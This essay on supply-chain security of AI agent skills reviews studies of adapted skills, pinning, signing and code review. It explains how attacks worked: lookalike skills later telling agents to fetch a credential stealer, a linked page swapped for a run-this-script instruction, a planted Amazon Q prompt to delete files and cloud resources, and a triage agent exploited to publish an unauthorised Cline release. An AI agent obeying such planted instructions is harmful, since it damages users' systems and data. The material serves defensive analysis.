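In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined edits in public forks of six popular skill collections. They identified 1,126 adaptations, each a branch in which someone had changed an existing skill. A language model labelled the changes, and two of the researchers checked 318 of the labelled records.

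One collection, Superpowers, supplied 61.6% of the adaptations. The last column shows figures that give large collections less weight, where Wu and colleagues calculated them. An adaptation can count in more than one row.

| Change | Share of adaptations | Share with large collections weighted down |
|---|---|---|
| Added a mandatory or prohibitive rule | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| Weakened or removed a constraint | 9.2% | 6.3% |
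| Adapted the skill to another agent or tool | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Added security-sensitive content | 18.6% | – |

Not all of these constraints are safety constraints. A limit on summary length, for example, could fall into the first or second row. Wu and colleagues have a label for adding a request for user confirmation, but removing one would fall under a broader label, such as a weakened constraint or a deleted step. Their figures therefore can't show how often people do what the developer did to step 3.

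Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that people rarely change a skill's instructions about interacting with the user. These instructions changed in only 1.6% of 188 skills that people had altered when copying them and 1.2% of 256 skills without a known source that had changed over time, or about three skills in each group. Most people apparently leave confirmation steps alone, which also keeps bad ones in place. Gao and colleagues advise authors to write these rules carefully from the start because later users rarely revise them.

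An edit aimed at something else can still affect a safeguard. Wu and colleagues found that changes to a skill's workflow, decision rules and constraints occurred together 3.5 times as often as expected by chance. Commit messages may not mention all of these changes. On average, they covered 63.4% of the kinds of change that the researchers found in the files. A reviewer therefore has to read the changed text to learn whether someone has removed a safeguard.

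### Whether owners' edits add risk

Wu and colleagues conclude that people who adapt skills often introduce new risks, because 18.6% of adaptations added security-sensitive content. To find it, they searched the added lines for text patterns associated with actions such as reading password files, contacting outside servers or installing packages. Of the matching lines, 73.1% were in SKILL.md or other documentation and 18.1% were in scripts, so a review that covers only code would miss most of them.

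Seddik disagrees about where the risk comes from. Modified copies of skills gain the ability to run commands more often than they lose it, but Seddik found that this net gain came from owners adopting another version of the skill. The edits owners made themselves added and removed capabilities about equally often.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. If a developer edits a copied skill to read a password file from a different folder, the edited line is new and adds to Wu and colleagues' total, even though the skill could already read a password file. Seddik compared such additions with the exact version that the owner had copied and found that most of them replaced content of the same kind. The patterns also match both an instruction to read a password file and a rule against reading it. Wu and colleagues say that a match marks a place to review and does not confirm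 a risk.

Seddik's comparison is therefore better evidence of whether owners' edits add dangerous capabilities on balance, and Wu and colleagues' figure is a better estimate of how much text reviewers would have to read. Both measures can miss the loss of a safeguard. For example, deleting the question in step 3 adds no text and gives the agent no new capability, but it makes an unapproved release more likely.

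Seddik's result also complicates the advice to keep copies up to date. A newer version may correct `run_tests.sh`, but it may also add new commands, so the owner of the copy has a reason to examine the update before installing it.

### Edits meant to improve security

An edit meant to improve security may fail to do so. *How Agent Skills Evolve* examined 876 commits intended to make a skill more secure. The study ran a Cisco scanner and a Snyk scanner on each skill before and after the commit and compared the number of high or critical findings.

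| Scanner | Fewer findings | No change | More findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 133 (15.2%) | 633 (72.3%) | 110 (12.5%) |
| Snyk | 95 (10.8%) | 717 (81.8%) | 64 (7.3%) |

Both scanners showed more improvements than deteriorations, though only slightly more on Cisco's, and neither detected any difference from most commits. This is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem. A skill that starts with no serious findings can't have fewer, and a scanner may not detect the benefit of a new instruction to ask the user before publishing. Adding a warning that names a dangerous command might even increase the number of findings. How well the results reflect real security also depends on the scanners' accuracy.

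The study does show that an author's intention to improve a skill is poor evidence that the skill measurably improved. It recommends regression-testing skills by repeating representative tasks after each edit. For `release-notes`, these should include cases where the project's tests fail, where it has none, and where the user declines to publish.

### Adaptations that make a skill safer

Adapting a skill can also make it safer, since the person who adapts it may know the local dangers better than its author does. A bank's developer, for example, may add a second approval before any release or remove a script that the bank doesn't need. Two studies offer some support for this. In Wu and colleagues' sample, people added firm rules more often than they weakened constraints, and some added checks to scripts or required the user's consent. Gao and colleagues found that changes to strict rules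 in locally maintained skills mostly added prohibitions.

Forks can also produce fixes. Zhu and colleagues classified 30,000 changes that forks had contributed to upstream projects and found that 42% corrected bugs, compatibility problems or security flaws. In the archive-library case, users of the abandoned tokio-tar were safer once they moved to a different fork. A rule of always using the unmodified original, or the most popular version, would sometimes keep people on the more dangerous version.

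These improvements tend to stay in the copy where people make them. In the median fork in Zhu and colleagues' sample, developers had offered only 7.2% of the fork's own commits to the upstream project, although upstream maintainers accepted about 90% of the contributions they received from forks. Many of the other commits were probably useful only to the fork itself. But if the bank's developer corrects a fault in `release-notes` and doesn't report it, every other copy keeps the fault.

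Adding a rule to a skill doesn't necessarily improve the model's behavior. Gringras's experiment with review instructions showed that wording meant to make models look harder for bias could make their answers less accurate. A new prohibition in SKILL.md may likewise have no effect or interfere with other instructions. Adaptation doesn't always make a skill less safe, but that is no reason to assume that a particular adaptation has made one safer. Anyone who claims an improvement needs the same kind of evidence as the original author.

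### Unchanged skills in changed surroundings

Three quarters of the copies that Gao and colleagues traced were almost word for word when they arrived, so they were unlikely to have lost safeguards at that point. But each one entered a project with its own files, tools and permissions, and perhaps a different agent.

Seddik found that copies in folders belonging to other agents often name tools that only Claude Code provides, and manual checks confirmed all 56 cases examined. About a third of copies between agent folders now cross from one agent platform to another. If the maintainer had written step 3 so that the agent asks the user its question through one of these Claude Code tools, an agent without the tool might ask in ordinary text, or it might skip the question and carry on. Seddik's data don't show what agents do in such cases.

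Converting a skill for another agent can accidentally remove a safeguard. Gao and colleagues found that 12.2% of the altered copies they examined had changes to adapt them for another agent. In one case, the new owner removed Claude-specific metadata so that the skill would fit a neutral format. The setting that stops Claude Code from starting a skill on its own is also Claude-specific metadata, so someone tidying up the file may delete it without realising that it was a safeguard.

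A project also keeps changing after a skill is copied into it. Of the locally maintained skills that Gao and colleagues examined, 24.3% had been edited to keep up with renamed files or replaced tools, compared with 5.3% of the altered copies. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers changes over time and the second covers changes made during copying, but they suggest that a skill needs regular maintenance to keep working in a changing project. Gao and colleagues point out that an agent may carry out outdated instructions that a person could notice and work around.

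A copy that has missed a fix can also work safely until its surroundings change. The old `run_tests.sh` works as long as it can find the project's tests. If the team later moves them to another folder, the script finds nothing to run and reports success, and the agent asks the user to approve an untested release. Comparing the script with the version the developer originally copied would show no difference, but rerunning the whole agent after the move, with a test that should fail, would expose the fault.

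## Whether the version reviewed is the version that runs

Someone who installs `release-notes` because a reviewer approved it assumes that the approved files are the ones now on their computer, and that the agent won't follow instructions from elsewhere that the reviewer never saw. In 2026, researchers and attackers showed several ways these assumptions can fail, sometimes without anyone editing the skill.

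### From the author to the running agent

Suppose a reviewer reads every file in the `release-notes` folder and finds nothing wrong. The skill still has to get from the maintainer to the user, and what arrives can differ from what the reviewer read:

- At the author's end, someone with a stolen login may publish under the maintainer's name.
- In the repository, the maintainer can add commits after the review, and so can anyone who gains control of the project or its address.
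- A registry may hold only a link to the repository, so its listing stays the same when the files behind the link change.
- The installer may request one version and receive another.
- The running agent may read web pages or download programs that the skill points to but that were never in its folder.

Registries differ in how much control they have over the version a user installs. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. ClawHub stores and distributes skills itself. Vercel's skills.sh lists skills in outside repositories, and its installer fetches them from GitHub. SkillsDirectory offers downloads from its website, but its command-line tool fetches skills from GitHub, so two people who choose the same listing could get different files.

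Publishers on skills.sh don't need to log in. The registry adds a skill when someone installs it using the registry's command-line tool with usage reporting switched on. A listing is therefore evidence that somebody installed the skill, not that its author submitted it. Holzbauer and colleagues also found 21,800 skills that were still in the registries' indexes but no longer in the repositories.

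### Pins, signatures, provenance and logs

Engineers have four main ways to check that a file is the right one and came from the right place.

Hash pinning fixes an installation to one exact version. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so any edit changes the hash. In Git, the pin is usually a commit's 40-character hash, which depends on every file in the project at that commit. Pinning a commit therefore fixes scripts such as `run_tests.sh` as well as `SKILL.md`.

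A publisher can digitally sign a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly those bytes. People lose keys and attackers steal them, so the open-source project Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a certificate that names the account and expires within minutes, and the publisher uses that certificate to sign the file. Users then check which account signed it.

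Build provenance is a record of how a piece of software was built. It lists the source repository and commit, the build service, the build instructions and the hash of the result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework, grades builds by how hard this record is to forge. Level 1 requires only that the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps. A skill made of text and scripts has no build, so its provenance is little more than a repository and a commit. The build record matters more for plugins that contain compiled programs or packages.

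A transparency log is a public list that its operator can extend but can't secretly rewrite. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains at the top. Altering an old entry would change the top hash. An installer needs only about 20 hashes to check that an entry is in a log of a million, because log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20. Sigstore keeps such a log for signatures, so a maintainer who monitors it can notice a release they didn't make.

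| Method | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash pin | The files are identical to the pinned version, provided the installer checks | That the pinned version is safe, or that content it links to hasn't changed |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key or account signed these exact bytes | That the files are safe, or that the rightful owner was using the account |
| Build provenance | A stated build service made the file by running a stated workflow from a stated commit | That the source is harmless, or that the workflow used the source a reviewer would read |
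| Transparency log | Someone publicly recorded this signature, and nobody has altered the record | That anyone examined the file or noticed the entry |

A signature shows who published a file, and a harmful file can have a valid one. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes copies of popular skills that included a real updater from the text editor Notepad++, with a valid signature. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file that the attacker had put in the same folder, which the signature didn't cover.

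The security firm AIR, which discovered this campaign, counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malicious files on 26 November, a figure that comes from AIR alone. By its account, 20 of the repositories were real developers' projects that the attacker had changed using a stolen GitHub access token. A user who checked only whether the files in those projects came from the right account would have accepted them.

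Provenance can mislead a reviewer in a similar way. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, describes a package on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, whose public repository held a harmless-looking program. Its publishing workflow sent PyPI a different file, which the attacker had uploaded by hand. PyPI accepted the file because it recognised the workflow's identity, a method that saves publishers from storing a password. A provenance record could have named the repository and workflow correctly, while anyone who reviewed the public source would have read the wrong program. To catch this, a reviewer would have to read the workflow too, or rebuild the package from source and compare hashes.

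### Skills that turned malicious after gaining installs

Zenity Labs' main case is a family of skills on skills.sh. On 2 July 2026, an attacker copied the whole source of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a repository with a similar name. By 5 July, skills.sh showed installs of the repository's skills, which were still identical to the genuine ones. On 11 July, the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and access keys. The skills kept their names, their listings and the installs they had already gained.

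The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The attacker put the harmful instructions in a secondary document, which the agent was supposed to open only if it needed to install Paperclip. Because of this staged loading, a reviewer who read only the SKILL.md files could have missed the attack even after 11 July.

Vercel and GitHub removed the family of skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of a report from Zenity Labs and 22 days after the skills had turned malicious. At that point the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. This figure adds up installs across related skills rather than counting separate people, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were. It is better evidence of how popular the skills looked to someone browsing the registry than of how much harm they did.

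Pinning would have helped some users. Anyone who had reviewed and pinned the version of 5 July would have kept the clean files, but anyone who first installed and pinned the skills after 11 July would have locked in the malicious version. Between those dates, the skill documents were clean, but the attacker had added malicious code to the Paperclip server itself on 6 July. A reviewer who read only the skills and pinned a commit containing that code would have approved it without reading it.

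A signature would have been less useful because it would have correctly identified the attacker's account as the publisher. That helps only users who know the real publisher's name.

### Content outside the reviewed files

A skill can also become dangerous without any change to its files. The Hacker News (2026) reports an experiment by AIR, which built a skill that appeared to create web pages with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following documentation at a web address that AIR owned. At first, that address led to the genuine documentation.

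AIR submitted the skill to a public collection with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. Every scanner AIR tried rated it safe. AIR then replaced the page behind the link with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but an attacker could have used the same method to run anything the agent had permission to run.

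AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News points out that this number comes only from AIR, which was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. There is better evidence for the method. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the contribution, its review and the skill file on GitHub, where the file was still available three months later. Hoppe found no malicious code in the file. The only thing wrong was the address, and most of the instructions were what a careful author would write for a new tool.

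Pinning versions, as The Hacker News advises, is generally sensible but would not have stopped this attack, because the pinned files would have matched their hashes both before and after AIR replaced the page.

A link in a skill can become harmful without the skill's author intending it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, September 2026) reports that the security firm Manifold Security found that some web addresses programmers had used as stand-ins in their examples now led to scams. The firm counted 349 skills that mentioned these addresses, along with 359,000 files on GitHub. Most of the programmers probably never expected anyone to visit the addresses, but an agent may not recognise that an address is only an example.

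The maintainer of `release-notes` could create the same weakness by moving the style guide from the skill's folder to a web page. Whoever controlled the page could then add a sentence telling the agent to publish without asking. If the guide stays in the folder, the pin covers it. If a skill has to download a program, it can specify the program's hash and stop if the download doesn't match. For pages that must stay current, the remaining protection is to limit what the agent can do after reading them.

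### Repository names that change hands

A GitHub address consists of an account name and a project name. When an owner renames their account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but others may be able to register the old account name. Someone who does so and creates a project with the same project name then controls the address that a registry still lists. GitHub prevents this by retiring the names of projects with enough downloads, so less popular projects remain vulnerable.

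Holzbauer and colleagues checked how many skills were open to such a takeover. They registered the abandoned account names and tested whether GitHub would let them reuse the repository names, without creating the repositories. Seven repositories were vulnerable, and 121 skills depended on them, 77 listed on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. On skills.sh, the median vulnerable skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. The researchers kept the account names so that nobody else could take them.

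This number is small compared with the 238,180 skills in the study. It is also a minimum, since the researchers had to register each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a report mainly about a later flaw, gives much higher figures of 925 hijacked skills and 134,000 affected agents, but AIR is the only source for them.

Holzbauer and colleagues advise the registries to distribute skills themselves, as ClawHub does, and to use snapshots that nobody can change afterwards. Pinning a skill to a commit also protects against a takeover if the installer enforces the pin. The new owner can put different files at the old address, but can't in practice give them the old commit's hash, so the installation should fail.

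Checks on a publisher's identity can fail if they rely on a name that someone else can acquire. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a project can authorise a GitHub repository to publish new versions without a password. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that npm identified the repository by its name, although GitHub also gives each one a permanent ID. The security firm Bloom Security found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total, and is the only source for both figures. GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. A registry that adopts signing for skills would need to avoid the same mistake, or someone who acquired a publisher's name could produce a valid signature.

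### Plugin4Shell: pins that the harness didn't check

Plugin marketplaces for coding agents let a reviewer approve one commit and pin the plugin to it. In September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't enforce these pins properly, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. Each harness requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked which commit it received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, and the harness would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

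Even if the reviewer had read the right code and the marketplace had recorded the right hash, the user would still have run different code. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) notes that users with automatic updating didn't have to click anything, because the harness fetched the substituted code by itself. GitHub's documentation for Copilot described pinned plugins as immune to later changes in the repository.

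The repair is simple. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, it takes one line of code to compare the installed commit with the pin and stop if they differ. The vendors' responses varied, however. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Harness | Fixed version | What the vendor has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | Release notes with nine items, none about the flaw |
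| Codex | 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | A move of consumer users to another product |

Anthropic privately confirmed to AIR that it had made a fix, and Google told AIR that it would not repair Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four companies, and no CVE number, the public identifier organisations use to track a known vulnerability. The Codex changelog is the clearest confirmation from a vendor that the check had been missing.

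AIR's claim that the flaw affected millions of agents warrants some caution, partly because AIR sells a competing marketplace. AIR also reports that the form of the attack used against three of the harnesses requires misleading names that GitHub doesn't allow, so a marketplace could block it by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. That restriction would not stop the form used against Gemini CLI. If AIR is right about GitHub, users of the other three harnesses who installed only GitHub-hosted plugins were probably not exposed, so the number of people who use a harness is a poor estimate of how many were at risk.

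Enforcing pins is a safety property of the harness. Testers can test it directly by setting up a harmless plugin whose repository supplies the wrong commit and confirming that the harness refuses to install it. Forks can lack this protection, as does any fork of Codex made before version 0.146.0 that hasn't merged the fix, even if every installed plugin has a correct pin.

### When to pin and when to update

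Pinning a version blocks both malicious updates and corrections. Copying a skill folder has much the same effect by accident, and most copies miss later changes. Automatic updating delivers corrections quickly, but it also lets whoever controls the source put new instructions on every user's computer. Pinning would have been safer than taking each update in the skills.sh case, while updating would have been safer with the faulty `run_tests.sh`.

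One compromise is to install an update only after it has been public for a while, in the hope that someone will detect it if it is malicious. The campaign that Zenity Labs studied suggests that the right delay depends heavily on the registry. Outside researchers reported one of the attacker's two PyPI packages in under two hours and the other within one hour, so waiting a day would have been enough. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. A waiting period protects users only if someone examines new releases in the meantime, and this seems to have happened much more on PyPI than on skills.sh.

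Delaying an update also delays any security fixes it contains. *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (2026) reports an analysis by the security firm Backslash of 12 security fixes to Codex in seven weeks. One fix closed a flaw that let a downloaded project run code without an approval prompt when the user asked to see what had changed in it. If the fixes were evenly spaced, a user who delayed every update by 22 days would have been missing about five of them at any time (12 × 22/49 ≈ 5.4).

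Users can't easily tell which updates are urgent either. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 covered connection problems and scrolling but didn't mention Plugin4Shell.

These cases favour different rules for the harness and for what people add to it. The harness enforces permissions and pins, so an outdated version can undermine every other protection. Users of a maintained harness should generally install its updates promptly. Skills and plugins from strangers are better pinned, with a person reading the changes before moving the pin. This review takes work. The skills in *How Agent Skills Evolve* averaged about nine recorded changes each, so a team using 20 such skills would have had roughly 180 changes to consider. Teams that can't keep up can use fewer skills or share the reviewing with others who use them.

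Installing harness updates promptly also replaces part of the tested system. If the maintainer tested `release-notes` in one version of Claude Code, staying on that version would preserve the test conditions but might leave a known vulnerability open. It is usually better to install the update and rerun the tests immediately, starting with a few cases in which the user declines to publish, and to limit the agent to drafting releases until those cases pass. Passing them isn't enough to re-establish the maintainer's claim, but a failure can reveal that the confirmation step has stopped working.

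## What human review catches in open-source projects

A team that pins its skills needs someone to read each change before updating the pin, but few users of `release-notes` are likely to do so. They rely on the maintainer to review contributions before accepting them, and perhaps on the belief that someone would have noticed any problem in a popular public project. Research on open-source software shows fairly well how far this trust is justified for code, but there is much less evidence about instructions, which make up most of a skill.

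### The argument from many eyes

Programmers often use the name Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, for the belief that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Meneely (2011), in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, quotes this best-known wording, which is by the open-source advocate Eric Raymond. Companies have used the idea to sell software. For example, the Linux company Red Hat commissioned a paper claiming that the security of open-source software follows directly from its openness, according to *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"*, a blog post by its competitor Microsoft.

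*Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that different users find different bugs, so more bugs get fixed, and sooner. It adds that users can hire a reviewer of their choice, and that developers take more care over their code when they know strangers will read it.

For openness to make a particular skill safe in this way, four things have to be true:

- Anyone can read the files that users actually run.
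- Enough competent people do read them.
- These people recognise a defect when they see it.
- Their findings lead to a fix that reaches users.

Skills already have trouble meeting some of these conditions, because most copies never get fixes and a package can install a program that isn't in its public source.

### How much reading goes on

Linux has thousands of contributors a year, but it also has a large volume of changes to review. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) reports that developers add more than 10,000 patches (proposed changes) to the kernel in each release cycle of about two and a half months, or more than 130 a day, with discussion spread over more than 200 mailing lists. The study looked for patches that had entered the kernel without apparent public discussion. *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do About It?* (2017), a book by a kernel contributor who praises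 the project's reviewers, still advises programmers to ask how many people will look at their particular code, and how many of those are good enough to find the bug.

On GitHub, contributors usually propose a change through a pull request, which a maintainer can discuss and then merge into the project. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, Thompson (2017) counted how often contributors merged their own pull requests without a comment from anyone. Ten more such merges were associated with 3.0% more reported issues and 1.7% more security bugs, after controlling for the project's size, age and popularity. These associations are in the direction that supporters of review would expect, but they are small, and Thompson used a neural network to estimate the number of security bugs.

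In the Chromium browser project, files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even allowing for file size. This finding comes from *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014), which covered 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities. In three other projects, Meneely had already found more vulnerabilities in files that many developers (roughly six or more) had changed.

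Extra reviewers probably didn't cause these vulnerabilities. Complicated and exposed code attracts both reviewers and attackers, and file size doesn't fully measure complexity or exposure. But the number of reviewers is poor evidence of safety. Reviewers' experience was more informative, because Chromium files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of security fixes.

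### Whether reviewers recognise a vulnerability

In an experiment, the researchers know what is wrong with the code, so they can tell whether reviewers recognised the defect or merely looked at the code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines. The change contained one of two flaws, both caused by failing to check the user's input. One was an SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets a user's text become part of a database command. The other let a user gain an advantage by entering a negative number.

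Of the 80 reviewers who were given code with the textbook flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) noticed the problem with negative numbers. The researchers then revealed that the code contained a vulnerability and invited everyone who had missed it to look again. Another 20 found it, and the remaining 60 did not.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether better instructions would help reviewers find security flaws. The 150 participants reviewed code with two flaws: an error message that exposed sensitive information and an outdated method of protecting passwords. The researchers told some participants to focus on security and also gave some of that group a checklist.

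| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the exposed information | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with a checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper's main result is that reviewers given a security instruction had eight times the odds of finding a vulnerability. The share who found the weak password protection roughly tripled, which is a large gain from one sentence of instruction. The checklists made no significant further difference, even the one written with the flaws in mind.

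Most reviewers apparently don't make a point of looking for security problems. In the survey behind *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), nine developers mentioned security when asked an open question about what they look for, while 111 said they considered it when asked about it directly. A maintainer's sincere assurance that they check contributions for security may therefore be weak evidence of what they usually do.

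Hiring experienced reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem either. In an earlier experiment that Thompson describes, 30 paid developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better at it. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

The participants in these experiments were all reading unfamiliar code for a researcher. A project's own reviewers know their code better and have a stake in the result, so they may do better than the experiments suggest. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 real reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The researchers collected the two groups separately, so these totals don't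 give an overall success rate, but the kinds of defect in each group were very different. The table lists some of these kinds.

| Defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Wrong calculation, for example of a memory size | 65 | 17 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Poor control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
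| Poor checking that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Reviewers caught defects visible in a few lines and missed those they could find only by running the code or understanding how distant parts fit together. They did worst on access and authenticity, which is a problem for agents because these areas include whether an agent has permission to publish and whether it should believe a sentence in the project's history.

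### The disputed test on Linux

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers would stop someone deliberately adding vulnerabilities. They sent Linux developers patches that were meant to be flawed, without telling them about the experiment. The patches came from false identities, according to the official timeline quoted in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Machek, 2021). The researchers called the patches "hypocrite commits" and wrote a paper arguing that such an attack was practical.

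The paper caused a scandal when the wider Linux community learned of it. Critics objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, and the researchers withdrew the paper, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) and its readers' comments. The university apologised and accepted the results of the Linux Foundation's investigation in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The researchers had sent four patches. Linux developers caught or ignored the three flawed ones, and the maintainer accepted the fourth, which turned out to be correct.

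Three flawed patches are too few to show how reliably review stops such attacks. If each had an independent chance *p* of getting through, all three would fail with probability (1 − *p*)³, which is above 5% for any *p* up to about 0.63. The result is therefore compatible both with a review process that lets through six in ten such attacks and with one that stops nearly all of them. An LWN reader added that a real attacker wouldn't have published a paper afterwards, so nobody knows how many similar patches have succeeded.

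The aftermath is more informative. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of Linux, banned the University of Minnesota and proposed reverting its earlier contributions, most of which had nothing to do with the experiment. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that developers had to review 435 contributions again. One developer explained on LWN that developers withdrew a proposed reversal if the original patch was sound. Sharma, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, reports that 37 reversals remained.

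On these figures, about one in twelve patches that had passed an ordinary review failed a second one by suspicious reviewers. The patches came from a single university, so the rate may not hold for other contributors. But the difference is consistent with the experiment on security instructions, in which people found many more problems once they had a reason to look for them. The second review also took the time of more than 80 developers, and no project could do that for every change.

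### When the reviewer is the attacker

Unlike the contributors in the Minnesota case, who were strangers to their reviewers, the attacker behind the xz Utils backdoor first became a trusted colleague. xz Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone as an unpaid hobby. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to send useful patches. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed for a second maintainer. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases.

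In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker control of many Linux servers. No independent reviewer checked the change before release, because the attacker was by then one of the two reviewers. Reading the public repository wouldn't have revealed the whole attack either, because part of it was in test files that looked like meaningless data, and a script needed to activate it was only in the release archive.

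Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slow. By then, it had reached mostly test versions of Linux distributions. Freund could trace the fault because the surrounding source code was public, but he started by measuring a running system, and a more efficient backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

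The maintainer of `release-notes` is in much the same position as Collin. An overworked volunteer has good reason to welcome a helper who has sent 30 sound patches. Those patches show the helper's skill, but an attacker seeking the right to publish could send the same ones. Requiring a second person to approve each release gives some protection, if the project has a second person whom the helper didn't bring in.

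### Releases that no reviewer approved

Competent, honest reviewers can also miss a change because they never get to read it. In July 2025, an outsider inserted a prompt into the public code of the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's coding agent to a popular code editor. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then shipped the prompt in an official release. According to Amazon, the outsider had exploited an access token with excessive permissions in the project's build system, and a syntax error kept the prompt from running.

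The prompt described the destruction in plain English, so almost anyone who read it would have rejected it. Amazon's failure was allowing changes to be released without anyone reading them. A syntax error protected users by luck, and no one could have cited it beforehand as a safeguard.

In February 2026, an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent, began with a workflow that used Claude to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) people filed on Cline's GitHub page. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that an unknown actor reportedly exploited this workflow. On 17 February, someone used a still-valid publishing token to release the unauthorised version on npm. It installed the OpenClaw harness on users' computers without their asking for it.

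Cline revoked the token and deprecated the release on the same day. It described OpenClaw as harmless and said it had found no sign that user data was exposed. *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, nevertheless lists the release as malicious code. Both descriptions can be right, because a harmless program becomes a threat when a stranger can install it, with all its permissions, on other people's machines.

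Anyone can file an issue, and maintainers normally treat issues as harmless text that they may read later. If an agent with access to the project's systems reads issues first, a stranger's text can affect those systems before any maintainer sees it. The usual rule that outsiders' changes need approval doesn't help, because an issue isn't a change. A project that uses such an agent needs to keep it away from publishing credentials and from anything that shares storage with the release process.

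### Reviewing instructions instead of code

None of the experiments on code review asked people to judge instructions for a language model. Instructions should be easier to review than code in some ways, because more people can read English than Python. A reviewer of `release-notes` needs no programming knowledge to notice that someone has deleted the question in step 3.

Subtler edits are harder to catch. Suppose a contributor proposes that the agent should "ask whether to publish, unless the user has already requested a release." Because the skill starts when the user asks to prepare a release, the agent could apply this exception nearly every time, even though it appears only to spare the user a redundant question. To notice the problem, the reviewer has to connect the new clause with the description at the top of the file, and reviewers of Chromium OS were weakest at spotting defects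 that depend on distant context.

The reviewer also has to predict how a model will interpret the sentence. Code has a defined meaning that a reviewer can look up, but one model may treat the clause as the user's approval to publish while another may still ask for approval, and the same model may vary between runs. Few reviewers would have guessed from the text alone that Gringras's strongly worded bias instructions would backfire.

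Programmers also know many familiar warning signs, such as the textbook SQL injection that 65% of reviewers found. Reviewers of skills have had little time to learn the equivalent signs. Given AIR's experiment with a replaced web page, it would be useful for them to check who can change the page behind every link.

A reviewer can test an edit to a confirmation step by running the old and new versions on the same few requests, including one in which the user hasn't agreed to anything. This takes minutes, can expose a bad edit, and is a better check than reasoning about the wording.

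### AI-written changes and AI reviewers

Coding agents make it easy to produce a pull request, but a person still needs time to read it. If a maintainer can review five contributions a week and agents help strangers send 20, the maintainer must read less carefully, turn most of them away or get help, most obviously from another AI system.

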